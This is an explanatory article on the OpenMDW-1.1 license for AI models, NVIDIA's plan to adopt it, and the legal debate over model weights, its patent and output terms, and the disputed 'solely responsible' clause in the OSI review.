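# The OpenMDW-1.1 License for AI Models and Its Adoption by NVIDIA

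## What was announced in May 2026, and what is a model license?

OpenMDW-1.1 is a license for AI models: a text of about 400 words that a developer publishes alongside a model to set out what other people may do with it. The name is short for Open Model, Data and Weights. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other shared software projects, released it on May 28, 2026. The same announcement carried a plan by NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, which also publishes models of its own. NVIDIA intended to use the license for future releases of four model families, which NVIDIA describes roughly like this:

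- Nemotron models are language models for software agents that reason, plan and use tools.
- Cosmos models generate simulated scenes that follow the laws of physics, and handle text, images, video, sound and action.
- Isaac GR00T models control humanoid and general-purpose robots, working from camera images and instructions in words.
- Ising models help to calibrate quantum computers and correct their errors.

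The Linux Foundation launched the first version of the license, OpenMDW-1.0, in 2025 with the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, the software that many developers use to build and train models (Linux Foundation, 2026). The only substantive change in version 1.1 is to a clause about lawsuits.

Both organizations presented the step as a way to make open models easier to use. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, said the license gives organizations "greater confidence to build, contribute, and deploy AI systems in the open". Kari Briski, NVIDIA's vice president of generative AI, spoke of helping to establish "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". These are press-release quotations from organizations promoting their own license and models, and neither speaker offered evidence. Michael Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programs, gave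 a more practical and specific reason in an interview for TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, though he was guessing at NVIDIA's motive. NVIDIA had been writing its own license terms, and Dolan thinks the company wants a simple license that everybody can understand, so that it no longer has to answer questions from everyone who uses its models.

### What a model release contains

A developer who releases a model puts a set of files online, often on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) has a long list of what the set can include. Most of it falls under five heads:

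- Architecture: the design of the neural network (how many layers it has, how they connect), in the form of code or a configuration file.
- Weights, or parameters: the numbers that the model learned in training. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 550 billion of them.
- Code: the scripts that prepare the data, train the model, test it and run it. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a language model processes, usually comes with these.
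- Data: the material the developer trained the model on, or some of it, and the sets of questions used for testing.
- Documentation: manuals, technical reports, and the "model card", a page that describes what the model is for and how well it works.

Architecture and weights are only useful together, because the weights are the numbers a network learned in training and the architecture specifies how to calculate with them. Someone who has both, and some code to run them, can operate the model on their own machines and train it further. Rebuilding it from scratch requires the training code and training data, which publishers often withhold.

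### What a license does

The law gives the makers and owners of such files certain exclusive rights, and other people need permission to do anything those rights cover. A license is that permission, together with any conditions the owner attaches. Nobody has to sign a public license. Under OpenMDW-1.1, a person accepts the terms by using the rights it grants. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) reproduces the license's full text.

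The license lists four kinds of rights. Suppose a company in Paris releases a translation model with its code, its manual and the ten million sentence pairs it trained the model on.

Copyright covers original expression, such as prose, pictures and program code. The company's manual and its training script both qualify, so a rival needs permission to paste the script into a product. The rival can still write a different script that does the same job, because copyright does not cover the underlying idea.

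A patent does cover the method. If the company holds a patent on a faster way of running translation models, other people need permission to use that technique in the countries where the patent is in force, even if they wrote all their own code and had never heard of the company. A copyright license alone would not protect them from a patent claim.

The database right is less familiar, particularly to Americans, because the United States has no equivalent. The European Union created it in 1996 to protect people who invest substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The ten million sentence pairs could qualify. Even if many of the sentences are too short or ordinary for copyright, someone who copied all or a large part of the collection could still infringe the company's database right.

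A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The company's recipe for filtering bad translations out of its data might be one, but publishing the recipe normally ends that status. A grant of trade secret rights in a public release therefore serves mostly to reassure users that the company will not later accuse them of misappropriating know-how that came with the files.

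Several of these rights can apply to the same file. Copyright covers a training script, for instance, and the script may also implement a patented method. Other files may be subject to fewer rights than their publisher supposes. Model weights, for example, are computed by a training process rather than written by a person. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to them.

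Another limit is that a publisher can license only the rights it holds or has authority to license, however the license is drafted. If some of the sentence pairs came from a newspaper, the newspaper keeps its copyright, whatever license the company in Paris puts on the collection.

### Permissive and copyleft licenses

OpenMDW-1.1 is a permissive license. Permissive licenses let people use, change and redistribute material under light conditions, usually that they keep the license text and copyright notices. The MIT, BSD and Apache licenses are well-known examples in software.

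A copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a changed version of a work to put that version under the same license as the original, according to the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that reviews open source licenses. The GNU General Public License, which covers the core of Linux, works this way. Some copyleft licenses are narrower, such as the Mozilla Public License, which applies this requirement only to the individual files that someone has changed.

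Suppose a medical software firm downloads a model, trains it further on its own records and sells the result. Under a permissive license, the firm can sell the new weights on whatever terms it likes, including terms that forbid its customers to pass them on. A copyleft license written for models would oblige the firm to give those customers the same freedoms it received. If the firm used the new model only in-house, most copyleft licenses would not require this, because their conditions apply only when the work is distributed. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) summarizes OpenMDW's position in the heading "Attribution, Not Copyleft". Users must keep the license and the notices, but they can otherwise do as they please with the derivative.

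The Open Source Initiative's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* recommends "non-reciprocal" in place of "permissive." It argues that every open source license permits use for any purpose, and that contrasting "permissive" with "copyleft" makes copyleft sound like a restriction. The complaint is fair, but the older term is still common, and the Linux Foundation uses it.

Many model licenses are neither permissive nor copyleft. They let anyone download the model's weights but restrict who may use them and for what. TechTarget gives the example of Meta's Llama license, which restricts commercial use above a certain number of users and bars people from using Llama to train competing models.

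### Open-weight and open source models

"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things. An open-weight model is usually one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its license, so Llama counts. Open-source software has available source code and a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. A model has no exact counterpart to source code, and people disagree about whether the training data should count as one. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) describes the traditional idea of open source as access to what one needs to study, modify and rebuild a system, which is much more than a file of weights.

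On May 29, 2026, the day after the OpenMDW announcement, the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted non-binding labels to clarify how open an AI model is. Their "Open Weights AI" label is narrower than the everyday term because it requires the weights and the code for running the model to be under an open source license. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code, and either the full training data or, where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, a detailed description of it. A model with restrictions on its use gets the label "Weights Available AI".

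By that standard, open source AI is rare. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, RedMonk sorted the 40 models in its sample that were not closed. Half were open weights in the G7's sense, half were weights available, and none was open source AI. A few models, including OLMo from the research institute AI2, come with weights, code and data, but RedMonk left them out of the sample because it considered them not competitive enough.

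### The Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, wrote OpenMDW with outside contributors and maintains the text. It names Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft as contributors, but not NVIDIA. The foundation dates to 2000, when it was called the Open Source Development Lab, according to the Linux Foundation's *It's not just the Linux operating system*. At first it existed to promote and protect Linux. It now also hosts projects such as PyTorch and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The directory FOSSFoundation.info lists it as a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which serve the common interests of their members.

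The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, is a California public benefit corporation and a charity under section 501(c)(3). It maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for open source licenses, and approves licenses that it judges to meet them. The OSI asks people to call software open source only if its license is on the approved list. It has no legal power to enforce this, but many companies and governments treat the list as authoritative.

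The Linux Foundation cannot add a license to that list itself and has to apply like anyone else. On August 13, 2026, eleven weeks after the release, Dolan asked the OSI's license review committee to approve OpenMDW-1.1. So when NVIDIA announced its plan in May, the license had the Linux Foundation's backing, but the OSI had not ruled on it.

### What NVIDIA promised

According to the body of the May 28 announcement, NVIDIA "plans to adopt" OpenMDW "across future releases". This wording is more reliable than the headline, "NVIDIA Adopts OpenMDW", or the summary, which has "will adopt". The Linux Foundation did not list the future models or give dates for them. The plan did not cover some of NVIDIA's other open families, such as Alpamayo for self-driving vehicles and Earth-2 for weather forecasting.

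The announcement did not relicense anything already published. A Nemotron model released under NVIDIA's earlier terms stayed under those terms unless NVIDIA later changed its license. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), an August post on the license project's own blog, likewise states that earlier models in the four families do not automatically become OpenMDW models.

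Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announced the new license for the firm's entire Trinity family of language models, including those already released. Users can therefore tell which license applies to a Trinity model from the family name, but for NVIDIA's four families they have to check the license that came with the particular model.

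## Why write a separate license for AI models?

The Linux Foundation argues that developers were publishing models under licenses meant for software, although much of a model release is not software. Its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* gives the example of a model under Apache 2.0, whose users may not know whether the license can apply to the weights, what rights they have over the outputs, or how patents, trade secrets and data licenses affect them.

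The most serious doubt is whether copyright covers model weights, the part of a release that most users want. If it doesn't, a copyright license may have very little effect on the weights.

### Does copyright cover weights?

Copyright protects works that a person created. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that most model weights fail this test. Its argument starts from guidance that the US Copyright Office issued in March 2023 on material made with AI. The Office refuses to register work that a machine produced without creative input from a human, and it compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. For example, when someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model chooses the rhymes and the words.

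That guidance covers outputs, but Henderson and Lemley extend it to weights by analogy. A developer chooses the training data and method, but an algorithm sets the billions of weights, and nobody decides that a particular one should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. On this reasoning, the developer has about as much claim to authorship of the weights as the user has to authorship of the poem.

Their second argument would apply even if a court found enough human authorship. US copyright does not extend to procedures, processes or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. They argue that compiled software derives from somebody's expression because a compiler translates code that a programmer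 wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any such text.

European commentators have been a little more open to authorship. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) says high-level control over training might make someone an author, but calls this debatable because the result is often unpredictable. It considers the functional nature of weights a bigger obstacle. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* sees no justification for a new special right to protect models.

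Other people might also own copyright in the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats training as compression of the training data, which would make the weights either a compressed copy or a derivative of other people's works. If a court accepted this, novelists and newspapers might have rights in the weights, while it would remain undecided whether the developer had any. Developers are unlikely to make this argument because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, copyright owners use it when they sue AI companies.

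Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file looks like a stream of data with commas in it. "It's basically data at that point," Dolan said, concluding that the file contains no copyrightable works. In a talk by one of the foundation's researchers, *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025), one slide states that nobody can copyright weights, but a later one calls them "likely uncopyrightable".

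Dolan is probably right, at least about the United States, but no court has confirmed it, so the cautious wording is better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent. Pamela Chestek, an open source lawyer, wrote that same month in the discussion of Dolan's submission to the OSI that nobody yet knows what legal regime, if any, protects models.

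### What the doubt means for users

If model weights aren't protected by copyright, nobody needs a copyright license to copy them, and the publisher can't use copyright law to enforce its conditions. Henderson and Lemley think an open source license is then "relatively meaningless".

The publisher may still have a contract with anyone who accepted its terms, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a firm downloads a model whose license forbids military use, then posts the weights on another site without the license. A stranger who downloads them there hasn't agreed to the license. The publisher could sue the stranger for infringement if the weights were copyrighted, but otherwise it probably has no claim. Its claim against the firm may be weak too, because some US courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying material that copyright law lets anyone copy.

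Uncertainty over whether copyright covers model weights is a serious problem for publishers who want to restrict what people do with them, but much less of a problem for someone using a model under a permissive license. If copyright covers the weights, Apache 2.0 gives the user permission to use them, and if it doesn't, the user needs no permission under copyright.

The MIT license contains no express patent grant. Apache 2.0 has one, but it applies to the "Work", which the license defines as a "work of authorship". Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, quoted that definition in the OSI discussion of Dolan's submission. If weights are not a work of authorship, a cautious lawyer could wonder whether the patent grant covers them. Neither license mentions the European database right, which Chestek thinks may apply to models.

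*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) describes how a publisher could release weights under a software license, wait until many people depend on them, and then demand royalties. The paper calls the matter an untested legal gray area. The publisher would need a right in the weights that the original license did not cover. If the law does not protect weights at all, the publisher has no basis for charging. Neither the foundation's launch post for OpenMDW nor its later explanation gives an example of a publisher trying this.

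OpenMDW deals with the gap by granting permission under all four kinds of rights, whichever turn out to apply. Its first sentence makes using the granted rights an act of acceptance. Osborne explains that this sentence is there because the usual assumptions of software licenses might not hold for weights that can't be copyrighted. In effect, the license relies on contract as a fallback, with the limits of contract. Chestek did not consider this a reason to reject the license.

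### The case for staying with Apache 2.0 or MIT

Fontana doubts that any of this calls for a new license. Fontana told TechTarget that, for permissive licenses at least, it is "fairly straightforward to map those license terms to the use ...". People in both software and AI also already understand Apache 2.0. Fontana saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW instead, and knew of no plans to use it in Red Hat's work.

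Not everyone at Red Hat agrees. *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (Caldeira, 2025), by the company's chief technology officer for Asia-Pacific, argued that putting a software license on weights can be legally ambiguous because software licenses do not deal with privacy, ethics or data rights. But OpenMDW has no terms on privacy or ethics either, and it leaves users to obtain any consents they need.

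Brian Behlendorf, formerly involved in the Linux Foundation, raised a similar objection to Fontana's on an OSI mailing list in June 2025. Behlendorf could not see what problem the license solved, and suggested that the foundation could have written a guide to publishing models under existing permissive licenses. The statement that outputs are unrestricted seemed unnecessary to Behlendorf, since nobody thinks the licenses of the compiler gcc or the office suite LibreOffice cover what people make with them. The Linux kernel project has also long accepted firmware that comes only as binary files, so Behlendorf saw no obvious reason why weights could not be distributed the same way. Steve Winslow (2025) replied for the foundation in *OpenMDW license* that it intended to seek OSI approval, but did not explain why the license was needed.

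Commercial model providers had begun to restrict what users could do with outputs, which the makers of word processors generally had not. Dolan argues in a 2026 submission to the OSI that this left a gap, because common open source licenses don't address outputs. An explicit statement about outputs modestly helps a user who has seen those restrictions, even if it changes nothing legally.

Publishers' behavior supports Fontana's view. Dolan acknowledged, in *NVIDIA Lends Support to OpenMDW Licensing Framework for AI Models*, that most providers of open models rely on MIT or Apache licenses. *Open Weight AI Model Licenses*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists Mistral 3, the largest Qwen3 models and GLM-4.6 among the models that use one of these licenses unmodified. DeepSeek began with a custom license and moved to MIT. These publishers evidently consider the risk from the ambiguity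 tolerable, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that people still disagree about whether standard open source licenses can govern weights.

*The Model Openness Framework*, a paper by the Linux Foundation's own researchers, describes weights as incompatible with licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, but its table of acceptable licenses allows any OSI-approved license for weights, including those two. Its preferred license for weights is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a data license the foundation already had. Publishers could have used that license if the only problem were that weights are data.

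The better argument for a separate license is convenience, because one license can cover the whole model package. When Arcee AI moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW, it said that Apache 2.0 covers code cleanly but leaves developers to reason separately about the weights, configuration files, evaluation materials and data.

### The Llama and RAIL licenses

Other publishers wrote their own terms, usually because they wanted more control than a permissive license gives. Meta's Llama licenses are the best known. Under the Llama 3 license, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license. Anyone who builds a new model on Llama 3 must begin its name with "Llama 3". An acceptable use policy forbids uses such as impersonating people without their consent and practicing law or medicine without a license. According to IntuitionLabs,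 Meta also withholds the license for its later multimodal Llama 4 models from individuals domiciled in the European Union.

RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. These licenses let people use, change and share a model, but forbid a list of uses that the publisher considers harmful. The image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM came out under OpenRAIL versions. One such license, from August 2022, forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Another forbids spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others.

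Most people would support the second rule, but the first is harder to apply. For example, a hospital that wanted a model to draft explanations of blood tests for a doctor to check would have to work out whether the ban covers that use. Fontana complains that custom licenses are unfamiliar and full of restrictions that may be well meant but are hard to interpret, so a lawyer has to review each one.

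There is little sign that the restrictions work as legal tools. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even though people were openly using image models to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the operators of websites doing this. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

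License terms can also be lost when a model is republished. White and colleagues describe developers who take a model with a restrictive license, train it further and publish the result under Apache 2.0, which the original terms do not allow. The next user sees a familiar license and has no reason to suspect a problem. White and colleagues also cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no license at all.

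### The Model Openness Framework

OpenMDW grew out of the Model Openness Framework (MOF), which White and colleagues published in March 2024. The MOF divides a model release into 17 components and grades the release on which of them the developer has published and under which licenses. It sorts the components into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it. Class I is the most complete.

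| Class | What the developer must add | What this lets users do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, change and redistribute the model, or build a product on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, plus the evaluation data | Study the training process and check the developer's claims |
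| I, Open Science | Training data, code that prepares it, weights saved during training, research paper | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

The framework keeps two ideas apart. Completeness is about how many of the components are available, and openness is about whether each has an open license. The classes measure completeness, but openness is a condition of entry. A developer who publishes every component and puts a RAIL license on the weights gets no class at all. (Training data is an exception. It has to be available, but the framework accepts it under any license or none.)

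The difficulty was matching licenses to components. To follow the framework's preferences, the Paris company with the translation model would put an OSI-approved license on its training script, CDLA-Permissive-2.0 on the weights, and a Creative Commons license on the manual. It would save the architecture and the weights as separate files, because they need different licenses. It would then add a configuration file listing the location and license of every component.

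According to Dolan's submission, academic researchers who wanted to use the framework found this complicated and asked for one license that could cover everything. Dolan does not name them or say how many there were. Osborne lists similar problems for producers and adds that users might not notice if a developer later changed the license on one file among many. In *The Model Openness Framework and Why AI Needs a New Open License*, a talk at the foundation's member summit in November 2024, White (2024) said that complexity had hindered broad adoption.

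This partly answers Behlendorf. The foundation had in effect already written a guide to publishing models under existing licenses, and people found it too hard to follow. But much of the difficulty arose because the framework called for a different license for each type of content. A simpler guide might have advised developers to put Apache 2.0 on the whole release, as many were already doing.

### Who wrote OpenMDW-1.0

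White presented OpenMDW as the remedy in that November 2024 talk and promoted it again in March 2025 as an MIT-style license. The finished text is dated April 23, 2025, and White's launch post followed on May 22. Osborne says the license reuses material from MIT, CDLA-Permissive-2.0 and a Creative Commons license, the three types of license it was meant to replace within a single release.

The launch post called OpenMDW the first truly permissive license designed from the ground up for machine learning models. Wind River's *The Model License* is another short permissive license for weights and related materials, and it also grants rights under copyright, patent and trade secret law.

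Lawyers drafted OpenMDW, with Winslow as the main editor and coordinator. The repository's README for the first version names eight contributors: Winslow, White and Dolan from the Linux Foundation, David Platz from Amazon, Jonathan Torres from Meta, John McBroom and Robert Shatto from IBM, and David Rudin from Microsoft. This confirms the list of companies that the foundation and TechTarget gave. For version 1.1, Dolan credits feedback from corporate legal teams but doesn't name the companies.

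Although all four companies helped write the license, only IBM appears among the adopters that Dolan listed for the OSI in August 2026. According to Fontana, Meta had recently been publishing models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses.

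## What does OpenMDW-1.1 allow, and what does it require?

OpenMDW-1.1 is nine short paragraphs long and lets people do almost anything with a model and the files that come with it. Its main requirement is that anyone who passes the files on must include the license text and the notices. In August 2026, people discussing the license on the OSI's review list disagreed about whether another paragraph adds a second duty and about which files belong to a single release.

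### The clauses in order

Under the first paragraph, people accept the terms by exercising the rights.

The license defines the Model Materials as "one or more machine learning models", including their architecture and parameters, plus "all related artifacts", such as data, documentation and software. This covers only what the publisher provides under the license, so a publisher can release the weights without the training data, and users have no claim to that data. White made the same point about version 1.0, explaining that the definition sets out what the license covers and does not oblige a publisher to include every item.

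The third paragraph grants permission, free of charge, to "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". The drafters took this phrase from the MIT license, which then lists examples: using, copying, modifying, merging, publishing, distributing, sublicensing and selling. OpenMDW omits these examples and instead names the kinds of legal rights involved: copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights "included or embodied" in the materials.

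Those last words probably limit the patent grant. Suppose a publisher holds one patent on a method its released model uses, and another on a technique for shrinking models that is unrelated to the release. The license covers the first patent, but a user who shrinks the model with the patented technique may need separate permission. Trademarks are not on the list of rights, so a user should not assume the license allows selling a product under the publisher's brand.

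The grant has no limits on purpose, industry or company size. It also applies to each part of a release separately. Dolan told the OSI that developers can take the data-preparation code out of a release and use it with a different model or with no model.

The license's fourth paragraph requires anyone who distributes "any portion" of the Model Materials to keep with it a copy of the license and the copyright and other origin notices that apply to that portion. For example, someone who distributes only the training script can leave out a notice that applies only to the dataset.

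Under the fifth paragraph, users lose their license if they sue anyone on the grounds that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a corresponding lawsuit against them.

Under its sixth paragraph, the license imposes no restrictions or obligations on using, changing or sharing a model's outputs, so a designer can sell a model's images without crediting the model or its publisher. But the publisher can give up only its own rights. If a language model reproduces three pages of a novel, the novelist's copyright still applies to those pages.

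The last three paragraphs protect the publisher. The seventh provides the materials "as is", without any promise that they are accurate or free of defects or other people's rights. The eighth makes the user "solely responsible" for clearing those rights. The ninth excludes the publisher's liability for damages. If a warehouse robot running an OpenMDW model injures someone, the warehouse's operator cannot count on recovering its losses from the model's publisher. Some of this protection may fail in countries that forbid such exclusions, and the warranty disclaimer applies only as far as the law permits.

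### How it compares with MIT and Apache 2.0

Dolan named MIT and Apache 2.0 as the OSI-approved licenses most similar to OpenMDW-1.1. OpenMDW is closer to MIT in length and wording, but like Apache 2.0 it has an express patent grant and a termination clause.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent grant | None stated | Yes | Yes |
| Data and weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered by name, including database rights |
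| Outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No restrictions |
| Notices when redistributing | License text and copyright notice | License text, applicable notices and the contents of any NOTICE file | License text and applicable notices |
| Statement of changes | Not required | Required in modified files | Not required |
| Termination over lawsuits | None | A patent lawsuit over the work ends the user's patent license | A patent or copyright lawsuit over the Model Materials ends all the user's rights |

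An Apache-licensed project can use a text file called NOTICE to list credits that later distributors must include. OpenMDW-1.1 drops this requirement and the requirement to state changes, which saves a little paperwork. A developer who changes a program can say which files are different, but further training may alter billions of a model's weights. The useful statement is then that someone trained the model further, which good documentation would mention anyway.

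A publisher that moves from MIT to OpenMDW-1.1 gives its users an express patent license and a clear statement about outputs, but also subjects them to a termination clause, which MIT does not have. For users of Apache 2.0, who already have a patent license and a narrower termination clause, the main gain is that OpenMDW-1.1 explicitly mentions weights and data.

### An example: from download to second model

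Suppose a software company in Toronto wants to summarize commercial leases. It downloads a language model released, along with code and a manual, under OpenMDW-1.1.

The company can download and run the model for free, without telling the publisher what it plans to do. It would be sensible to save a copy of the license and a list of the files, in case the publisher later changes the page.

The company then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 20,000 leases. The license requires nothing at this stage. As TechTarget notes, users need not publish their modifications or contribute them back. The company can also keep the leases secret. It needs the right to use them for training, which depends on its agreements with clients and on copyright and privacy law.

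Next, the company sells access to the model. Customers upload a lease and receive a summary, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The notice requirement applies to people who distribute a portion of the Model Materials, and these customers receive only outputs. OpenMDW does not define "distribute", but open source lawyers usually don't treat remote access as distribution. The Affero GPL, a copyleft license, has a clause for software used over a network because the ordinary GPL's conditions would not apply to that use. If the company later sells an app that contains the weights and runs on customers' laptops, it must include the license and notices with the app.

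The company owes the publisher no share of its revenue and doesn't need another license, however many customers it gains. It may promise customers that the summaries are accurate, but it would have to pay for any mistakes itself because the publisher gives no warranty.

A year later the company posts its fine-tuned weights online, under terms that forbid commercial use. OpenMDW allows this because it is not copyleft. The company has to include a copy of OpenMDW-1.1 and the original notices. It does not have to publish the leases or its training code, or describe its changes. It also does not have to include the original model's name in the new model's name, as Meta's Llama 3 license would require.

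Recipients who find two licenses in the same folder may not know which one to follow, so the company should explain that its own terms apply to the fine-tuned version. Those terms do not affect the original model, which people can still get from its publisher under OpenMDW.

The license does not settle whether the notice requirement applies when fine-tuning has changed every weight, since arguably no "portion" of the original remains. The company has little reason to test this argument, because including a text file is so easy. Its case would be stronger if it published only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users load alongside the original model, because an adapter need not contain any of the original weights.

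Finally, the company has its model write 500,000 summaries and trains a smaller model on them, which developers call distillation. OpenMDW does not restrict outputs, so the company can do this even if the smaller model competes with the original publisher's products. It can release the smaller model under any terms, without the OpenMDW text, if it built the model from its own code and weights. If it reused the original tokenizer, it has to include the license and notices with that file.

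### Does "solely responsible" create a duty?

The eighth paragraph makes the user "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the Model Materials, obtaining any consents that a use requires, and carrying out any due diligence or other investigation. Version 1.0 has the same paragraph. A law-firm commentary on LexBlog said the paragraph places due diligence and rights clearance "squarely on the licensee", but did not discuss what happens to a licensee who does neither.

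The agreement grants rights "subject to your compliance" with its terms, so if the paragraph creates a duty, a user who neglects it could lose the license.

Chestek, the open source lawyer, thinks a court could read it that way. Users would then have a duty they could not perform, because nobody knows yet whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful. They could hardly get permission for millions of web pages, especially if the model's publisher has not disclosed which pages it used.

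Chestek worries most about what a publisher might do if a copyright owner sued it over the Toronto company's use of the model, on the theory that the publisher shares liability for its users' conduct. To reduce its exposure, the publisher could announce that the company's license had ended because the company never cleared the training data. The company might then lose its whole business for lacking a clearance that nobody could have obtained. Chestek would not tell a client that a license with this risk was an acceptable open source license.

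Dolan replied that the paragraph only assigns risk. If someone needs to clear rights for a particular use, the publisher will not do it and does not promise that anyone has. Dolan pointed out that the paragraph does not contain "you shall clear" or "you must obtain", and that it joins its three items with "or", where a list of duties would normally have "and". If the third item were a duty, every user would also have to investigate a model before running it. Dolan knew of no permissive license that requires this. Apache 2.0's warranty disclaimer similarly makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use of the work is appropriate.

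Dolan also cited the Eclipse Public License 2.0, another OSI-approved license, but it was a less helpful example. Shuji Sado, who chairs Open Source Group Japan, found similar wording in two places in the Eclipse license. One is a disclaimer like Apache's, but the other expressly makes it a condition of the license that recipients take sole responsibility for securing any other rights they need. Sado still considered Dolan's reading more natural, but thought Chestek's concern was reasonable.

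The Eclipse example also gives Dolan some support, because its drafters wrote "as a condition" when they wanted to impose a condition, and OpenMDW's eighth paragraph has no such wording.

Chestek was not persuaded, and asked what the paragraph was for. Courts generally try to give every provision of a contract some effect. If the "as is" paragraph already means that the publisher promises nothing, a judge might look for an additional meaning in the longer paragraph that follows. Chestek also cited Kenneth Adams's standard manual on contract drafting, which classifies "is responsible for" as language of obligation and advises against it because it is confusing. Chestek suggested replacing the phrase with "It is recommended that you".

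Dolan conceded that this was "probably fair drafting criticism" and offered to explain the intended meaning in the license's FAQ and to take a clarifying sentence to the drafters. A new sentence would help only with future releases, since models already published keep the license text they came with. For those models, Dolan thought public guidance from the Linux Foundation would be more useful.

Dolan's reading is probably right, and a court would have good reason to avoid the strange result Chestek describes. But the Linux Foundation is not a party to the license between NVIDIA and someone who uses a Nemotron model, so its guidance would be evidence of what the drafters meant rather than a promise from NVIDIA. John Colagioia, another participant in the OSI discussion, was uneasy about depending on publishers to treat the paragraph as advice, and wrote that licenses have to account for people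 who do not act in good faith. Sado had already drafted a sentence that would remove the doubt by stating that nothing in the agreement independently requires users to obtain or clear anyone else's rights.

### When a release contains other people's code

Few developers write every file in a release themselves. Suppose the Paris company releases its translation model with a text-cleaning tool that an independent developer published under the MIT license. Chestek raised a case like this because the definition of Model Materials is not limited to the publisher's own work, so the tool might come under OpenMDW as well.

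Dolan answered that OpenMDW does not automatically relicense anybody's code, and that the result depends on how the company labels the tool:

- If the company includes the tool unchanged and labels it as MIT-licensed, the tool is probably not part of the Model Materials. Users follow the MIT license for that component and OpenMDW for the rest.
- If the company modifies the tool and puts its modifications under OpenMDW, both licenses apply to the modified file, and users have to comply with both.
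- The company probably cannot replace the MIT license with OpenMDW, because it does not own the tool.

Chestek pointed out that Dolan had missed the case where the company leaves the tool unchanged but still distributes it under both licenses. This could easily happen, since OpenMDW's appeal is that one license covers everything. The MIT license also allows sublicensing, and a sublicense can grant fewer rights than the original. The company might therefore claim that its users received the tool subject to OpenMDW's extra terms.

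Dolan accepted this as a fourth possibility but did not think it changed the outcome. The MIT license gives permission to anyone who obtains a copy, so every user of the translation model also has a license directly from the tool's developer, which the company cannot take away. A user who broke OpenMDW's terms could lose the right to use the company's own materials but could still use the tool under MIT. Chestek had described layered GPL licensing in much the same way. On this point the two lawyers disagreed more about which licenses apply than about whether the user could keep the tool.

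The practical risk is greater when the other license is more restrictive than MIT. If the Paris company had included a dictionary whose owner allows only non-commercial use, a business customer who relied on the OpenMDW file could infringe the owner's rights, and the disclaimers would make it hard to recover anything from the company. White therefore told publishers to highlight any components under other licenses. Users have to comply with those licenses too, which can mean supplying source code.

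Caldeira described OpenMDW-1.0 as the default for any component not explicitly covered by another license. This is convenient for unlabeled files that the publisher wrote, but the default is wrong if the publisher copied a file from elsewhere and lost its license notice.

### Where do the Model Materials end?

Developers often put a model's weights on Hugging Face, its code on GitHub and its technical report on a third site. The license does not define a "release" or require the files to appear together, and it allows the Model Materials to include more than one model. Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer, asked how a user could tell what counts as part of the Model Materials. The answer affects both what users may use and how much they could lose under the termination clause.

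Fontana thought a cautious user might have to treat everything a publisher ever releases under OpenMDW-1.1 as one growing set of Model Materials. By comparison, nobody considers all Apache Software Foundation projects one work because they share the Apache license. In another message, Fontana gave the example of a copyright claim over model A, hosted on Hugging Face, ending a user's license to the documentation for models B and C on GitHub. Fontana doubted that the drafters intended this but found the text unclear.

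Dolan confirmed that they did not intend it. The definition refers twice to materials "provided to you" under the agreement, and each time a publisher provides materials, it makes a separate agreement for them. A claim about model A therefore has no effect on documentation the publisher provided separately for models B and C. The phrase "one or more" models covers publishers who release several variants as a set. If a publisher spreads one release over several sites, everything it provided together falls under the same agreement.

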